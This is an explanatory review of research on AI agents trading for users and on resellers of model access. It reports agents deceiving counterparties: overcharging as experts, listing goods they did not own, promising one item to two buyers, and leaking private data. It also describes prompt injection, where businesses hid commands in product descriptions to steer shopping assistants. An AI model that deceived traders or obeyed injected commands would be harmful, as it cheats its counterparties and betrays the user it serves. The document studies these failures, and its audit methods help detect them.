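GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The main one-round result also holds for at least one other company's model. When Erlei had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play both sides, all customers entered markets with liability and none entered those without it. Claude experts with self-interested instructions always undertreated and overcharged in markets without rules, and those with no stated goal often did. But Claude customers also refused to enter when the experts maximised the joint payoff, whereas nearly all GPT-5.1 customers entered.

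Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested five models from three companies in a different setting, in which a buyer and a seller haggle and one may know the other's price limit. A separate AI judge rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Agents who knew the other side's limit scored between 1.0 and 1.3 with every model. They gained nothing from it, because the less informed agents opened with tougher offers and got more than half of the gains. When the researchers trained a small model to earn more from bargaining, it got better deals and became less honest. Training experts for profit may therefore lead to more fraud even if their owners don't ask for it.

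The prompts are a more serious limitation. They included instructions to pretend to be a participant in an experiment and not to break character, so GPT-5.1 may have treated fraud as a legitimate move in a game. The prompt with no stated goal was not neutral either, because outside the liability markets it included a reminder that experts had no legal obligation to solve anyone's problem. An expert that a company deploys to serve customers might behave differently.

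Even small changes in a prompt can affect how agents behave. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same self-interested character to GPT-5.2 either in a paragraph or in a list of points. When two such agents played a repeated game of trust, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often if the description was a list. The same change altered cooperation by about one percentage point with DeepSeek-V3.2. The near-universal fraud by GPT-5.1 is less likely to depend on such details when the prompt explicitly asks for profit than when it states no goal.

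Reputations in these markets were also private, since each customer knew only its own history with an expert. The simulations did not include public ratings or the staked guarantees that Lei and colleagues tested. Ratings could warn customers about undertreatment, but not about overtreatment or overcharging, which customers don't notice. Stakes have a similar weakness, because a customer has to know about the fraud to challenge it.

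Studies of people give mixed evidence on whether competition reduces fraud. In an experiment where experts could build reputations, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, found significantly more fraud when experts competed on price. Rasch and Waibel (2015), *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, used the German automobile association's checks on real garages and found that more intense competition reduced the incentive to overcharge. That incentive was stronger for garages that were in financial trouble or cared little about their reputation. Unlike a garage's customers, who can warn their neighbours, each customer in the GPT-5.1 markets had to discover every cheat for itself.

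## AI agents that buy and sell for their users

A person who lets an AI agent trade for them depends on both that agent and the strangers' agents it trades with. Someone selling a phone this way relies on her own agent to describe it honestly, get a fair price and keep her address private. She can lose money if her agent accepts too little or if a buyer's agent backs out after she has turned other people away.

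She can also exploit others through her agent. She might tell it to cheat, or it might cheat without her knowledge, for instance by selling the phone to two people. The second buyer will hold her responsible either way.

### A second-hand market run by agents

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a local second-hand market, similar to Craigslist, in which every trader was a language-model agent with an invented owner. Each agent started with a few items from real eBay listings, a minimum price for selling them, and something to buy below a maximum price. Agents searched, haggled, arranged meetups or shipments, and rated one another. The platform counted a deal as complete once both sides confirmed it. Sellers in the market that Lei and colleagues built cheated by misdescribing quality. *BazaarBench* also recorded who owned each item, so the researchers could see when an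 agent sold something it did not have.

The standard instructions told agents to get as much as they legitimately could for their owners, list only what they owned, describe it truthfully and keep personal information private.

The researchers ran three of these markets, each with 100 agents, for 30 simulated days. One ran on GPT-5.5, one on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one on GPT-5.4-mini. They then made copies of each market as it stood on day 30 and ran each copy for seven more days. In each copy, 20 agents switched to a model being tested, while the other 80 kept the original model. The 20 agents either kept their ordinary instructions, kept them but also faced deadlines, or were told to exploit other traders. The tested models were GPT-5.5 (the April 2026 version), GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini (both March 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and OpenAI's older open model GPT-OSS-120B. Testing all five models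 in each market with each set of instructions took 45 runs.

Wang and colleagues looked for six types of failure. The table shows the total number of attempts by all five tested models, including those that the platform blocked.

| Failure | Example | Ordinary instructions | Deadlines | Orders to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated condition | Listing a phone in good condition as "like new" | 9 | 6 | 1,056 |
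| Item not owned | Listing a phone the seller does not have | 34 | 31 | 233 |
| Double promise | Promising one phone to two buyers | 71 | 107 | 116 |
| Early confirmation | Confirming a purchase before it arrives | 188 | 202 | 284 |
| Privacy and payment | Sharing a phone number, or asking for payment outside the platform | 1,011 | 884 | 2,056 |
| False reputation | Claiming 200 five-star reviews that do not exist | 26 | 40 | 37 |

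The privacy failures include photos that agents sent without choosing to protect details such as a house number, even though no stranger had tricked them into it. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 chose to protect 150 of the 156 photos it sent, GPT-5.4 chose to protect 142 of 241, and GPT-5.4-mini chose to protect 36 of 206. DeepSeek-V4-Pro protected one photo in 34, and GPT-OSS-120B protected none of its 61.

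### One phone, two buyers

In one of the runs with deadlines, a seller with a single phone promised it to a buyer. About eight hours later, a second buyer, a GPT-5.4 agent that needed two purchases to meet its deadline, matched the seller's counter-offer of $61.10. The seller then sold the phone to the first buyer, and the second buyer inspected it two hours after the sale.

Wang and colleagues recorded how far each failure got. A double promise counts as considered if the seller's recorded reasoning shows the seller considering it, and as attempted once the seller acts. In this case, accepting an offer did not reserve the item, so the platform did not stop the seller. The second deal meant that the failure had passed two more stages, because it had reached another trader and that trader had acted on it. The final stage is when both deals complete or one falls through. The platform recorded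 two completed sales of one phone.

Once a second buyer had agreed, the failure almost always reached its final stage, as it did for 350 of the 353 double promises in the three original markets.

All five tested models made double promises under ordinary instructions. There were 71 attempts: 28 by GPT-5.4-mini, 16 by GPT-5.5, 12 by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 8 by GPT-OSS-120B and 7 by GPT-5.4. Many were apparently oversights. In 32 attempts, the model did not consider the double promise in its recorded reasoning. In 24 it did, and the other 15 had no recorded reasoning.

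Agents sometimes agreed to sell the same item to more than one buyer, and noticing the problem did not always stop them. A GPT-5.5 agent with one tablet promised it to a buyer for $27, then offered it to another buyer as a backup, and the second buyer accepted. In its reasoning, the agent called this "a potential double sale situation which is problematic", but it confirmed both sales. A GPT-5.4-mini agent relisted a phone charger it had already sold, made deals with three buyers, and sent counter-offers to three more.

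Sellers could see the deals they had already made, but the screen didn't mark items as promised or sold. A person selling a charger would probably notice that it was gone.

Promising the same item to two buyers can be exploitation even if nobody planned it, because the seller may gain at the second buyer's expense. If one buyer in five fails to turn up and a failed deal earns nothing, a $60 phone earns $48 on average when promised to one buyer and $57.60 when promised to two. The seller gains $9.60, while the second buyer faces a four-in-five chance that the phone will already be gone. A platform could prevent most of this by marking an item as reserved when its seller accepts an offer.

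### Trading against a deadline

The deadline instructions required three sales within five days and two purchases within three days, and gave each agent a $400 bill to pay. They also told agents to sell only what they owned and said that the pressure was not an instruction to break rules.

All five models attempted more double promises under these conditions. This was partly because the tested agents traded more, making 1,084 deals as sellers, up from 916. But attempts also rose from 7.8 to 9.9 per 100 of these deals.

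Deadlines may have made buyers less careful too. Among purchases that passed a later check of the goods, the share in which the seller had misdescribed the item, listed it without owning it or promised it to someone else rose from 13.5% to 19.3%. In nearly all of these cases, the seller had promised the item to someone else. The increase falls just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and it did not appear in the GPT-5.5 market.

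Agents under pressure did not lie more about their goods. Attempts to overstate an item's condition or list something the seller did not own fell slightly, from 43 to 37. An owner who tells an agent to sell quickly may therefore harm strangers without asking for anything dishonest.

### What cheating earned

In the last set of runs, the 20 agents had instructions to get money out of other traders, for example by listing goods they did not own. The original rules against lying stayed in place, and the models resolved this conflict very differently.

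The first two columns of figures below show the share of the tested sellers' deals that completed even though the item was missing or in worse condition than advertised. The last two show average weekly earnings per agent, assuming that a buyer who inspects such an item will discover the problem and refuse the item.

| Tested model | Tainted deals, ordinary instructions | Tainted deals, orders to exploit | Earnings with working inspections, ordinary instructions | Earnings with working inspections, orders to exploit |
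|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% | $31.50 | $40.95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% | $21.95 | $6.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% | $18.94 | $24.96 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% | $8.69 | $11.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% | $7.17 | $6.95 |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% | $17.65 | $18.18 |

With orders to exploit, the share of tainted deals more than doubled, and the kind of deal changed. Under ordinary instructions, 126 of the 141 tainted deals involved an item the seller had already sold to someone else, and only 15 involved an overstated condition or an item the seller never had. Under orders to exploit, that second group grew from 15 to 244.

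With some models, an owner can make an honest agent deceive others by adding a paragraph to its instructions. GPT-5.4 attempted four false listings under ordinary instructions and 746 with the added paragraph. In 649 of the 746, it considered the deception in its recorded reasoning. GPT-5.5 attempted only five with the paragraph, fewer than under ordinary instructions.

Without the assumption about inspections, average earnings rose from about $20 a week to $33, and most of the extra money came from items the sellers never had. One GPT-OSS-120B agent listed a like-new Dyson vacuum cleaner for $150 after noting in its reasoning that the vacuum was "phantom". It accepted an offer at that price and asked the buyer seven times for a phone number and six times for payment in advance.

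The buyer inspected the vacuum, but the simulator's inspection returned a quality score stored with the listing and did not check whether the item existed. In 1,407 of the 1,422 completed deals that a working inspection would have stopped, the buyer saw a score consistent with the seller's description.

If inspections had worked, instructing agents to exploit others would have raised average earnings by only 53 cents, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.4, which cheated most often, would have lost more than two thirds of its income. Cheating was therefore profitable mainly because buyers could not examine what they were buying, as is the case with many online purchases.

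The $33 figure also depends on a rule that leaves out items whose recorded cost was more than ten times their sale price. Without that rule, the increase could be due to chance. The simulation had no refunds, disputes or owners who might step in. A week is also too short to show how much future business an agent would lose from a bad rating, so the figure is better evidence of the immediate gain from cheating than of whether cheating is profitable in the long run.

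### Assistants that take the first offer

Buyers' agents can choose badly even when good information is available. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated markets in which assistants ordered meals or hired contractors for up to 100 customers. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as tacos and free parking, and an order that missed even one of them was worth nothing. The assistants searched for suitable businesses, asked the businesses' agents for details, and paid for one of the offers they received.

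When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some of this text cited invented awards or reviews, and some was meant to scare customers away from competitors. The most direct method was prompt injection, which hides commands to the assistant in text it reads. One command was to always choose a particular restaurant. A stronger version described a made-up emergency in which the competitors had closed because of food poisoning or were under investigation for fraud.

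Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the stronger commands sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injected commands often redirected every payment to the manipulator. Invented awards and reviews also influenced the two small models.

Even assistants that resisted manipulation were poor at comparing offers. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some tests. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but when hiring contractors it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13%. Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but an assistant can't know that without comparing them. A poor or overpriced business can therefore win customers just by replying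 quickly.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones compare options better. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. Five small open models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, took the first hotel on the list at least 88% of the time, so a booking site could sell them almost any room by putting it at the top.

Most of the other 23 models weighed price against quality, but their priorities differed widely, and users had not chosen those priorities. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at $393. For one extra point on a ten-point review score, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 a night, while GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller version, would pay $500. Users who don't know this may pay for luxury they never asked for, and a site that can tell which model is booking could set its prices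 based on what that model will pay.

Sales talk can also lead shopping agents to choose a more expensive product. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed shopping models two closely matched products and added one sentence to the description of one of them, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. At equal prices, six different additions each won at least 95% of choices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest, a seller could charge about $121 for $100 headphones and still win half of the choices. The added sentence might be useful information if it were true, but the model had no way to check. The full set of tests used GPT-4o, so newer models may be harder to sway.

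A seller's agent may start making inaccurate claims about a product without the seller's knowledge. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote the descriptions of software tools they were selling, under instructions that didn't mention competitors or honesty. The descriptions became less accurate with all five models tested as sellers, and came to advertise information that the tools supplied in fewer than half of cases.

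### When one side has the stronger agent

An honest agent can still do badly for its user if the agent on the other side is better at bargaining. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran in December 2025, in which 69 of its employees traded real belongings. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents then negotiated without further human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already had. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

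Anthropic secretly ran three other versions of the same market. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost users 12% to 13% on a typical trade. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was.

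Users with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices or sales, so users could not make up for a weak model with tougher instructions.

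Getting a better price from a weaker agent is hard bargaining rather than exploitation. Users are more exposed to abuse by the company that supplies their agent. It could promise its best model, quietly use a cheaper one and keep the savings, and Project Deal suggests that few users would complain. Nobody lost money in the experiment, because the goods were exchanged according to the version in which everyone had Opus.

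*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also finds that stronger models negotiate better. In simulated supply contracts, they realised more of the available value and were less likely to accept a contract that left them worse off than no deal. But the agents took about three rounds to agree, when fully rational ones would have needed 1.25. After subtracting the value lost to delay, they achieved only 66% of the possible value, compared with 96% for fully rational agents.

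Giving both sides a stronger bargainer can reduce their combined gains. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a buyer and a seller together to maximise profit, the results favoured the seller, and the two agents gained less in total than before training.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which trade failed without any deception. The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and six trades per round would have captured all the possible gains. People made five to seven trades per round in a similar experiment published in 1962. GPT-5.4 agents averaged about three, because they kept improving their offers by a cent and often failed to close the deal. In their worst round, they captured 36% of the possible gains. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini bargained less stubbornly and captured 91% by the final round.

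People who have no agent could be at a bigger disadvantage. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car rental market in which half of the 200 customers received an assistant. The rental contracts automatically added an optional extra costing up to $12, which customers had to cancel online before a deadline. Customers without an assistant usually read the terms but cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant with permission to cancel for them raised that to 97%.

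These assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when rental companies could not change their prices. When the companies could, they raised the basic rate, which reduced the saving to $8.70. In economic theory, customers without assistants might pay for such savings through higher basic rates, and a simpler model of this market predicted that they would spend an extra $3.60 a day. In the simulation, companies also cut their hidden fees, so these customers' spending rose by only about 40 cents a day, too little to distinguish from no change. This result depends on how companies set those fees, and it held for one pair of mid-sized open models.

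The rental companies could protect the fee by accepting cancellations only by phone, which lowered the success rate with an assistant to 13%.

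## Buying access to AI models from third parties

An AI agent that trades for its user runs on a language model, which the company behind the agent often rents. Few companies can train a model like GPT-5, and the largest downloadable models need more hardware than most companies own, so most pay for each request, often through several intermediaries, any of which can cheat.

### From the developer to the buyer

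A developer, such as OpenAI or Meta, trains the model. OpenAI keeps GPT-5 closed, so only OpenAI and its partners can run it. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, the billions of numbers that determine a model's answers, so any hosting company can run a copy. Routers, also called gateways, pass requests on to many developers and hosts, so their customers need only one account. Resellers buy access on their own accounts and sell it to others, sometimes against the developer's terms. A single request may pass through a reseller, a router and a host before it reaches a model.

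The buyer's program sends a question and the name of a model to an endpoint, the web address where a company offers that model. It receives only an answer, a charge and a count of tokens, the short pieces of text, usually a word or part of one, that sellers bill for. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) points out that nothing in this exchange proves that the advertised model wrote the answer. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because a reseller can instruct any model to give any name.

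The buyer therefore can't check which model it is paying for, and the seller can switch to a cheaper one at any time, for all requests or only some. The seller also counts the tokens, so it can bill for more than the model used.

### The profit from replacing one request in ten

Suppose a reseller handles 100,000 requests a month for GPT-5, each with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. OpenAI's official prices in late 2025 were $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the reseller pays $125 for input and $1,000 for output, or $1,125 in total. If it charges its customers 5% more than that, it earns $56.25.

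Now suppose it sends one request in ten to a model that costs a tenth as much. It saves 90% of the cost of those requests:

0.1 × 0.9 × $1,125 = $101.25.

Its profit rises to $157.50, which is 2.8 times what it earned honestly. In general, if *m* is the honest margin on a request, *c* the cost of the real model, *c*′ the cost of the substitute and *ρ* the share of requests replaced, the profit per request is

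*m* + *ρ*(*c* − *c*′).

Competition among resellers pushes *m* down but leaves the saving from cheating unchanged, so the temptation grows as honest margins shrink.

Buyers are unlikely to notice if a seller sometimes substitutes a weaker model. If the real model answers 90% of a customer's questions correctly and the substitute answers 60%, using the substitute for one request in ten lowers the overall rate by three points, to 87%. On a test of 200 questions, chance alone often moves the score by two or three points.

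### Resellers that researchers relied on

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (March 2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested resellers that they call shadow APIs. An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a service. These resellers sell access on their own accounts, don't disclose where it comes from, and serve countries that the models' developers exclude. Many of their customers are researchers in China, where OpenAI does not sell access. Others want a lower price or can't use the official payment methods.

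To find these resellers, the team started with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 and identified 92 whose published code called a commercial language model. Of these, 21 used a shadow API. The team searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same web addresses, collected any new addresses, and repeated the search until there were no more. They found 17 resellers and 187 research papers that had used them. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and only one reseller had a valid company registration, so a cheated customer would have had trouble finding anyone to sue.

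Zhang and colleagues tested three of the resellers, labelled A, E and H, in depth. They chose these three because each was popular, was open to the public and offered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The team tested eight models from each reseller, 24 endpoints in total, between September and December 2025.

The main test was fingerprinting, in which software sends each endpoint a fixed set of questions, compares the answers with those of known models and identifies the closest match. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At three more, it was the advertised model, but the match was unusually loose. The researchers also tried the method on six of their own endpoints, where they knew which model was running. It wrongly flagged honest service 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, so false alarms probably don't explain many of the 11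 mismatches.

The resellers did not necessarily charge less than the developers. Zhang and colleagues describe three price patterns, with these examples:

| Reseller | Advertised model | Closest match | Price compared with the official one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 7 times as high |
| A | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | The same |
| H | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 9% higher |

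Four of the 11 mismatches don't look like attempts to save money, because the closest match was a newer or more capable model than the one advertised. For instance, the model Reseller H sold as GPT-5 mini looked like the full GPT-5. Careless routing would explain these cases better than fraud.

The closest match may also be wrong. The model that resellers A and E sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should do much worse. These resellers may have served a stronger model that was missing from the reference set, or GPT-5 with unusual settings.

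Reseller A's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below Google's on the same mathematics problems, and its DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 39 points below DeepSeek's. Fingerprinting suggests that reseller A was answering requests for DeepSeek-Reasoner with DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason at length before it answers. Reseller E's models scored an average of less than 3 points below the official services on mathematics and science.

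The worst result came from endpoints that passed the fingerprint test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have supplied the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. Each reseller's answers agreed with Google's on almost the same share of questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%, which suggests a common cause. This could be a shared supplier or a test setting that all three handled differently from Google.

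Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no relationship between a reseller's price and the loss of accuracy. A modest relationship could have gone undetected in such a small sample, but the examples in the table show that a high price did not guarantee good service.

The harm extends to people who never dealt with a reseller, because researchers have built on published findings about GPT-5 or Gemini that may describe a different model. Safety research is especially vulnerable. One technique for getting Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer harmful requests produced an average harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google but about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher who relied on a reseller would have judged Google's model safer than it was.

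To illustrate the cost, Zhang and colleagues suppose that 30% of the 187 papers, or about 56, had to repeat their experiments. At $50 to $500 per paper for access to models and $2,000 for a researcher's time, the total would be between $115,000 and $140,000. This total is hypothetical. The team did not repeat any of the published experiments, so nobody knows how many of the results are wrong. Some may be impossible to check, because four of the 17 resellers have since closed.

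Better-known intermediaries show similar signs. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten unnamed commercial gateways. The researchers' software recognised 97% of GPT-5's answers when they came directly from OpenAI. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5. The software recognised at least 92% of the answers from four of them, but only 13% from the worst. Another gateway's GPT-4o often failed to recall details from earlier in a 25-turn conversation, whereas GPT-4o accessed through OpenAI recalled them every time. That gateway may have switched models, or it may have deleted part of the conversation to save tokens.

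### Differences with innocent causes

An endpoint can differ from the original model without any fraud. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. The endpoints were run by nine companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run the original models themselves and compare the answers.

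A language model rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers compared whole collections of answers. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted how often both had the same character in the same position. The distance between the endpoint and the genuine model is

(agreement within the genuine answers) + (agreement within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (agreement between the two).

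Suppose two genuine answers agree at 20% of positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint, but a genuine answer and an endpoint answer agree at only 17%. The distance is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.17 = 0.06. The distance should be close to zero if both collections come from the same model, so the test flags an endpoint when it is larger than chance would normally produce. Each test cost less than a dollar.

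It flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of those endpoints was about as far from Meta's model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints all passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, but the researchers did not share the work with any of the companies before publishing it.

The researchers do not accuse any company of selling a different model. A host may have quantized the model, which means storing its weights with less precision so that it can run on cheaper hardware. The host may have added a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies text as coming from that host, or made a mistake in the software that picks each word. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any such change.

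Quantization is a borderline case. It saves the host money and can make answers worse, so a host that promises the original weights and secretly quantizes them is exploiting its customers. If the host promises only "Llama 3.1 8B", it is less clear that quantization breaks any terms.

More recent tests confirm that hosts of the same model often differ. Bruckner used simple requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, because models differ in which answers they give most often. Of 34 pairs of hosts offering the same model through the router OpenRouter, the answers from 10 differed by more than the model's normal variation. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, found differences in 14 of 15 such pairs and traced them to quantization and the hosts' software. A customer who treated every difference as fraud would therefore accuse many honest hosts.

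### Catching a cheat without accusing honest hosts

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes an audit that tries to ignore innocent differences. It relies on the fact that a host's settings affect all its answers, while a host that uses a different model for one request in ten adds a few answers that don't fit with the rest.

The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, which limits the method to models with published weights. It sends the endpoint 200 different prompts, then uses its own copy to calculate how likely the model would have been to choose each token in the answers. An unlikely token is surprising, and its surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. Each answer receives the score

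*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

If the model's own answers to a prompt have an average surprise of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, an answer with a surprise of 115 scores 3.5.

A host that runs the model at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choices are, will return more surprising answers overall. The auditor therefore adjusts the temperature of its own copy until the scores average roughly zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

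Mei and colleagues set a limit on how many answers can stand out before the audit flags a host. They ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and chose a limit that each combination would exceed at most 5% of the time. In one version of the test, the limit was seven answers out of 200. If a host replaces one request in ten, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, and the audit catches the host only if enough of these stand out to push the total above seven.

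The researchers tried the audit on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, judging by their documentation and a short test. It wrongly flagged most of them less than 1% of the time, and none more than 6.9% of the time. To measure how well the audit detects cheating, they mixed real answers from cheaper or older models into the genuine model's answers. The table shows the chance of detecting a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

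| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a close relative | 89% | 100% |

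The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations tested. The other three, with rates of 0%, 33% and 42%, all involved the previous version of the advertised model, which produces text much like its successor's. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the 33% rate to 62% and the 42% rate to 71%, but the 0% rate did not change.

Allowing for settings that honest hosts use, such as one that discourages a model from repeating itself, greatly affects the test results. When Mei and colleagues left such settings out of the legitimate range, the audit flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. But when they adapted Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same range, it no longer detected any of the 10% substitutions they tried.

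Even a fairly weak audit can make cheating unprofitable if customers repeat it. The reseller in the earlier example earned $56.25 a month honestly and $157.50 by replacing one request in ten. If an audit were available for the model it sells, its customers could run the audit every month and leave for good if the reseller failed. Assume that after a pass, there is a 95% chance that they stay for another month. With a false-alarm rate *f* and a detection rate *d*, an honest reseller earns an average total of 56.25 / (1 − 0.95(1 − *f*)), and a cheating one earns 157.50 / (1 − 0.95(1 − *d*)). Without false alarms, honesty is more profitable once the detection rate reaches about 10%. With a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the detection rate has to reach about 19%, because an honest reseller also loses customers and so has less future income to lose by cheating. A detection rate of 33% is enough in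 either case.

This deterrent works only on resellers that expect to stay in business under the same name. An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in access charges and takes a few minutes of computing, but a small customer may still not bother. Dishonest providers can also defeat some audits, so passing one is weaker evidence of honesty than failing one is of a problem.

Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models such as GPT-5, so they have to compare the reseller's answers with the developer's. This works only for people who can access the official service and trust it.

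### Paying for tokens nobody used

A seller can supply the right model and still overcharge for it. Lin and colleagues checked what the ten gateways charged for GPT-4o against their published prices and reported token counts. Eight gateways billed correctly, one charged 7.6% too much, and another charged 62.8% too much. The study does not establish whether the overcharges were deliberate.

The check might not reveal an inflated token count. One of the eight gateways with a correct bill reported 365,097 output tokens for the test requests, compared with 201,060 when the researchers sent the same requests to OpenAI. The gateway may have returned much longer answers or overstated the token count.

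Inflated token counts are hardest to detect in models that reason before they answer. The buyer pays for the reasoning, but developers often show only a summary, partly because competitors could use the full text to train their own models. A short answer may come with a bill for thousands of tokens that the buyer never sees. The hidden reasoning is a credence good, like the repairs and treatments that experts overcharged for in simulated markets.

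In *Token Inflation* (May 2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues examined three proposed methods for auditing token counts. They acted as a dishonest provider and tried to raise the bill without being detected. With the most permissive method, they inflated the count of hidden reasoning tokens by 1,469% on average, which would turn an honest $100 bill for reasoning into a $1,569 one. Even when the auditor could read all the reasoning, they added 51%, partly because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way.

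These figures show how much a provider could inflate its counts without those audits detecting it. Hoque and colleagues did not examine any company's real bills and offer no evidence that any provider does this. An anonymous reseller would have less to lose by doing so than a large developer, which would risk its whole business.

All three methods rely on evidence from the provider, such as its own token counts or a record of the reasoning. Hoque and colleagues argue that a reliable audit needs evidence that the provider does not control. Secure hardware could count the tokens and sign a receipt. For hidden reasoning, the hardware would also have to confirm that the model produced the text being counted. The researchers did not build such a system, and running one at scale could be expensive.

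Even with a perfect meter, a provider could set its model to reason longer than necessary. The buyer would then pay for tokens that the model used but did not need, which resembles overtreatment more than overcharging.

### When a supplier cuts off access

A buyer that receives the right model and an accurate bill can still be vulnerable if it can't easily switch suppliers. Suppose a company would have to spend $60,000 to rebuild and test its product with a different model. Its supplier could raise the annual price by up to $60,000 before leaving would pay off within a year. This kind of price rise is called hold-up. If the company keeps a second supplier connected and switching costs only $5,000, the first supplier could raise its price by far less. A supplier may also stop selling, which would force the buyer to pay for the switch immediately.

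This happened in early June 2025 to Windsurf, which made a coding tool that let programmers choose among models from several developers. Anthropic's Claude was one of its recommended options. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all its direct access to three Claude models, according to Windsurf's announcement, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), published by its later owner, Cognition. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay. Other hosts could supply some access to the same models, but not enough at such short notice.

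Windsurf stopped offering these models directly to users on free plans and trials, although they could still connect their own Anthropic accounts. It also warned of short-term capacity problems and cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. That June, The American Bazaar reported that Anthropic had already declined to give Windsurf direct access to its new Claude 4 models at launch, while competing tools such as Cursor and Devin received it.

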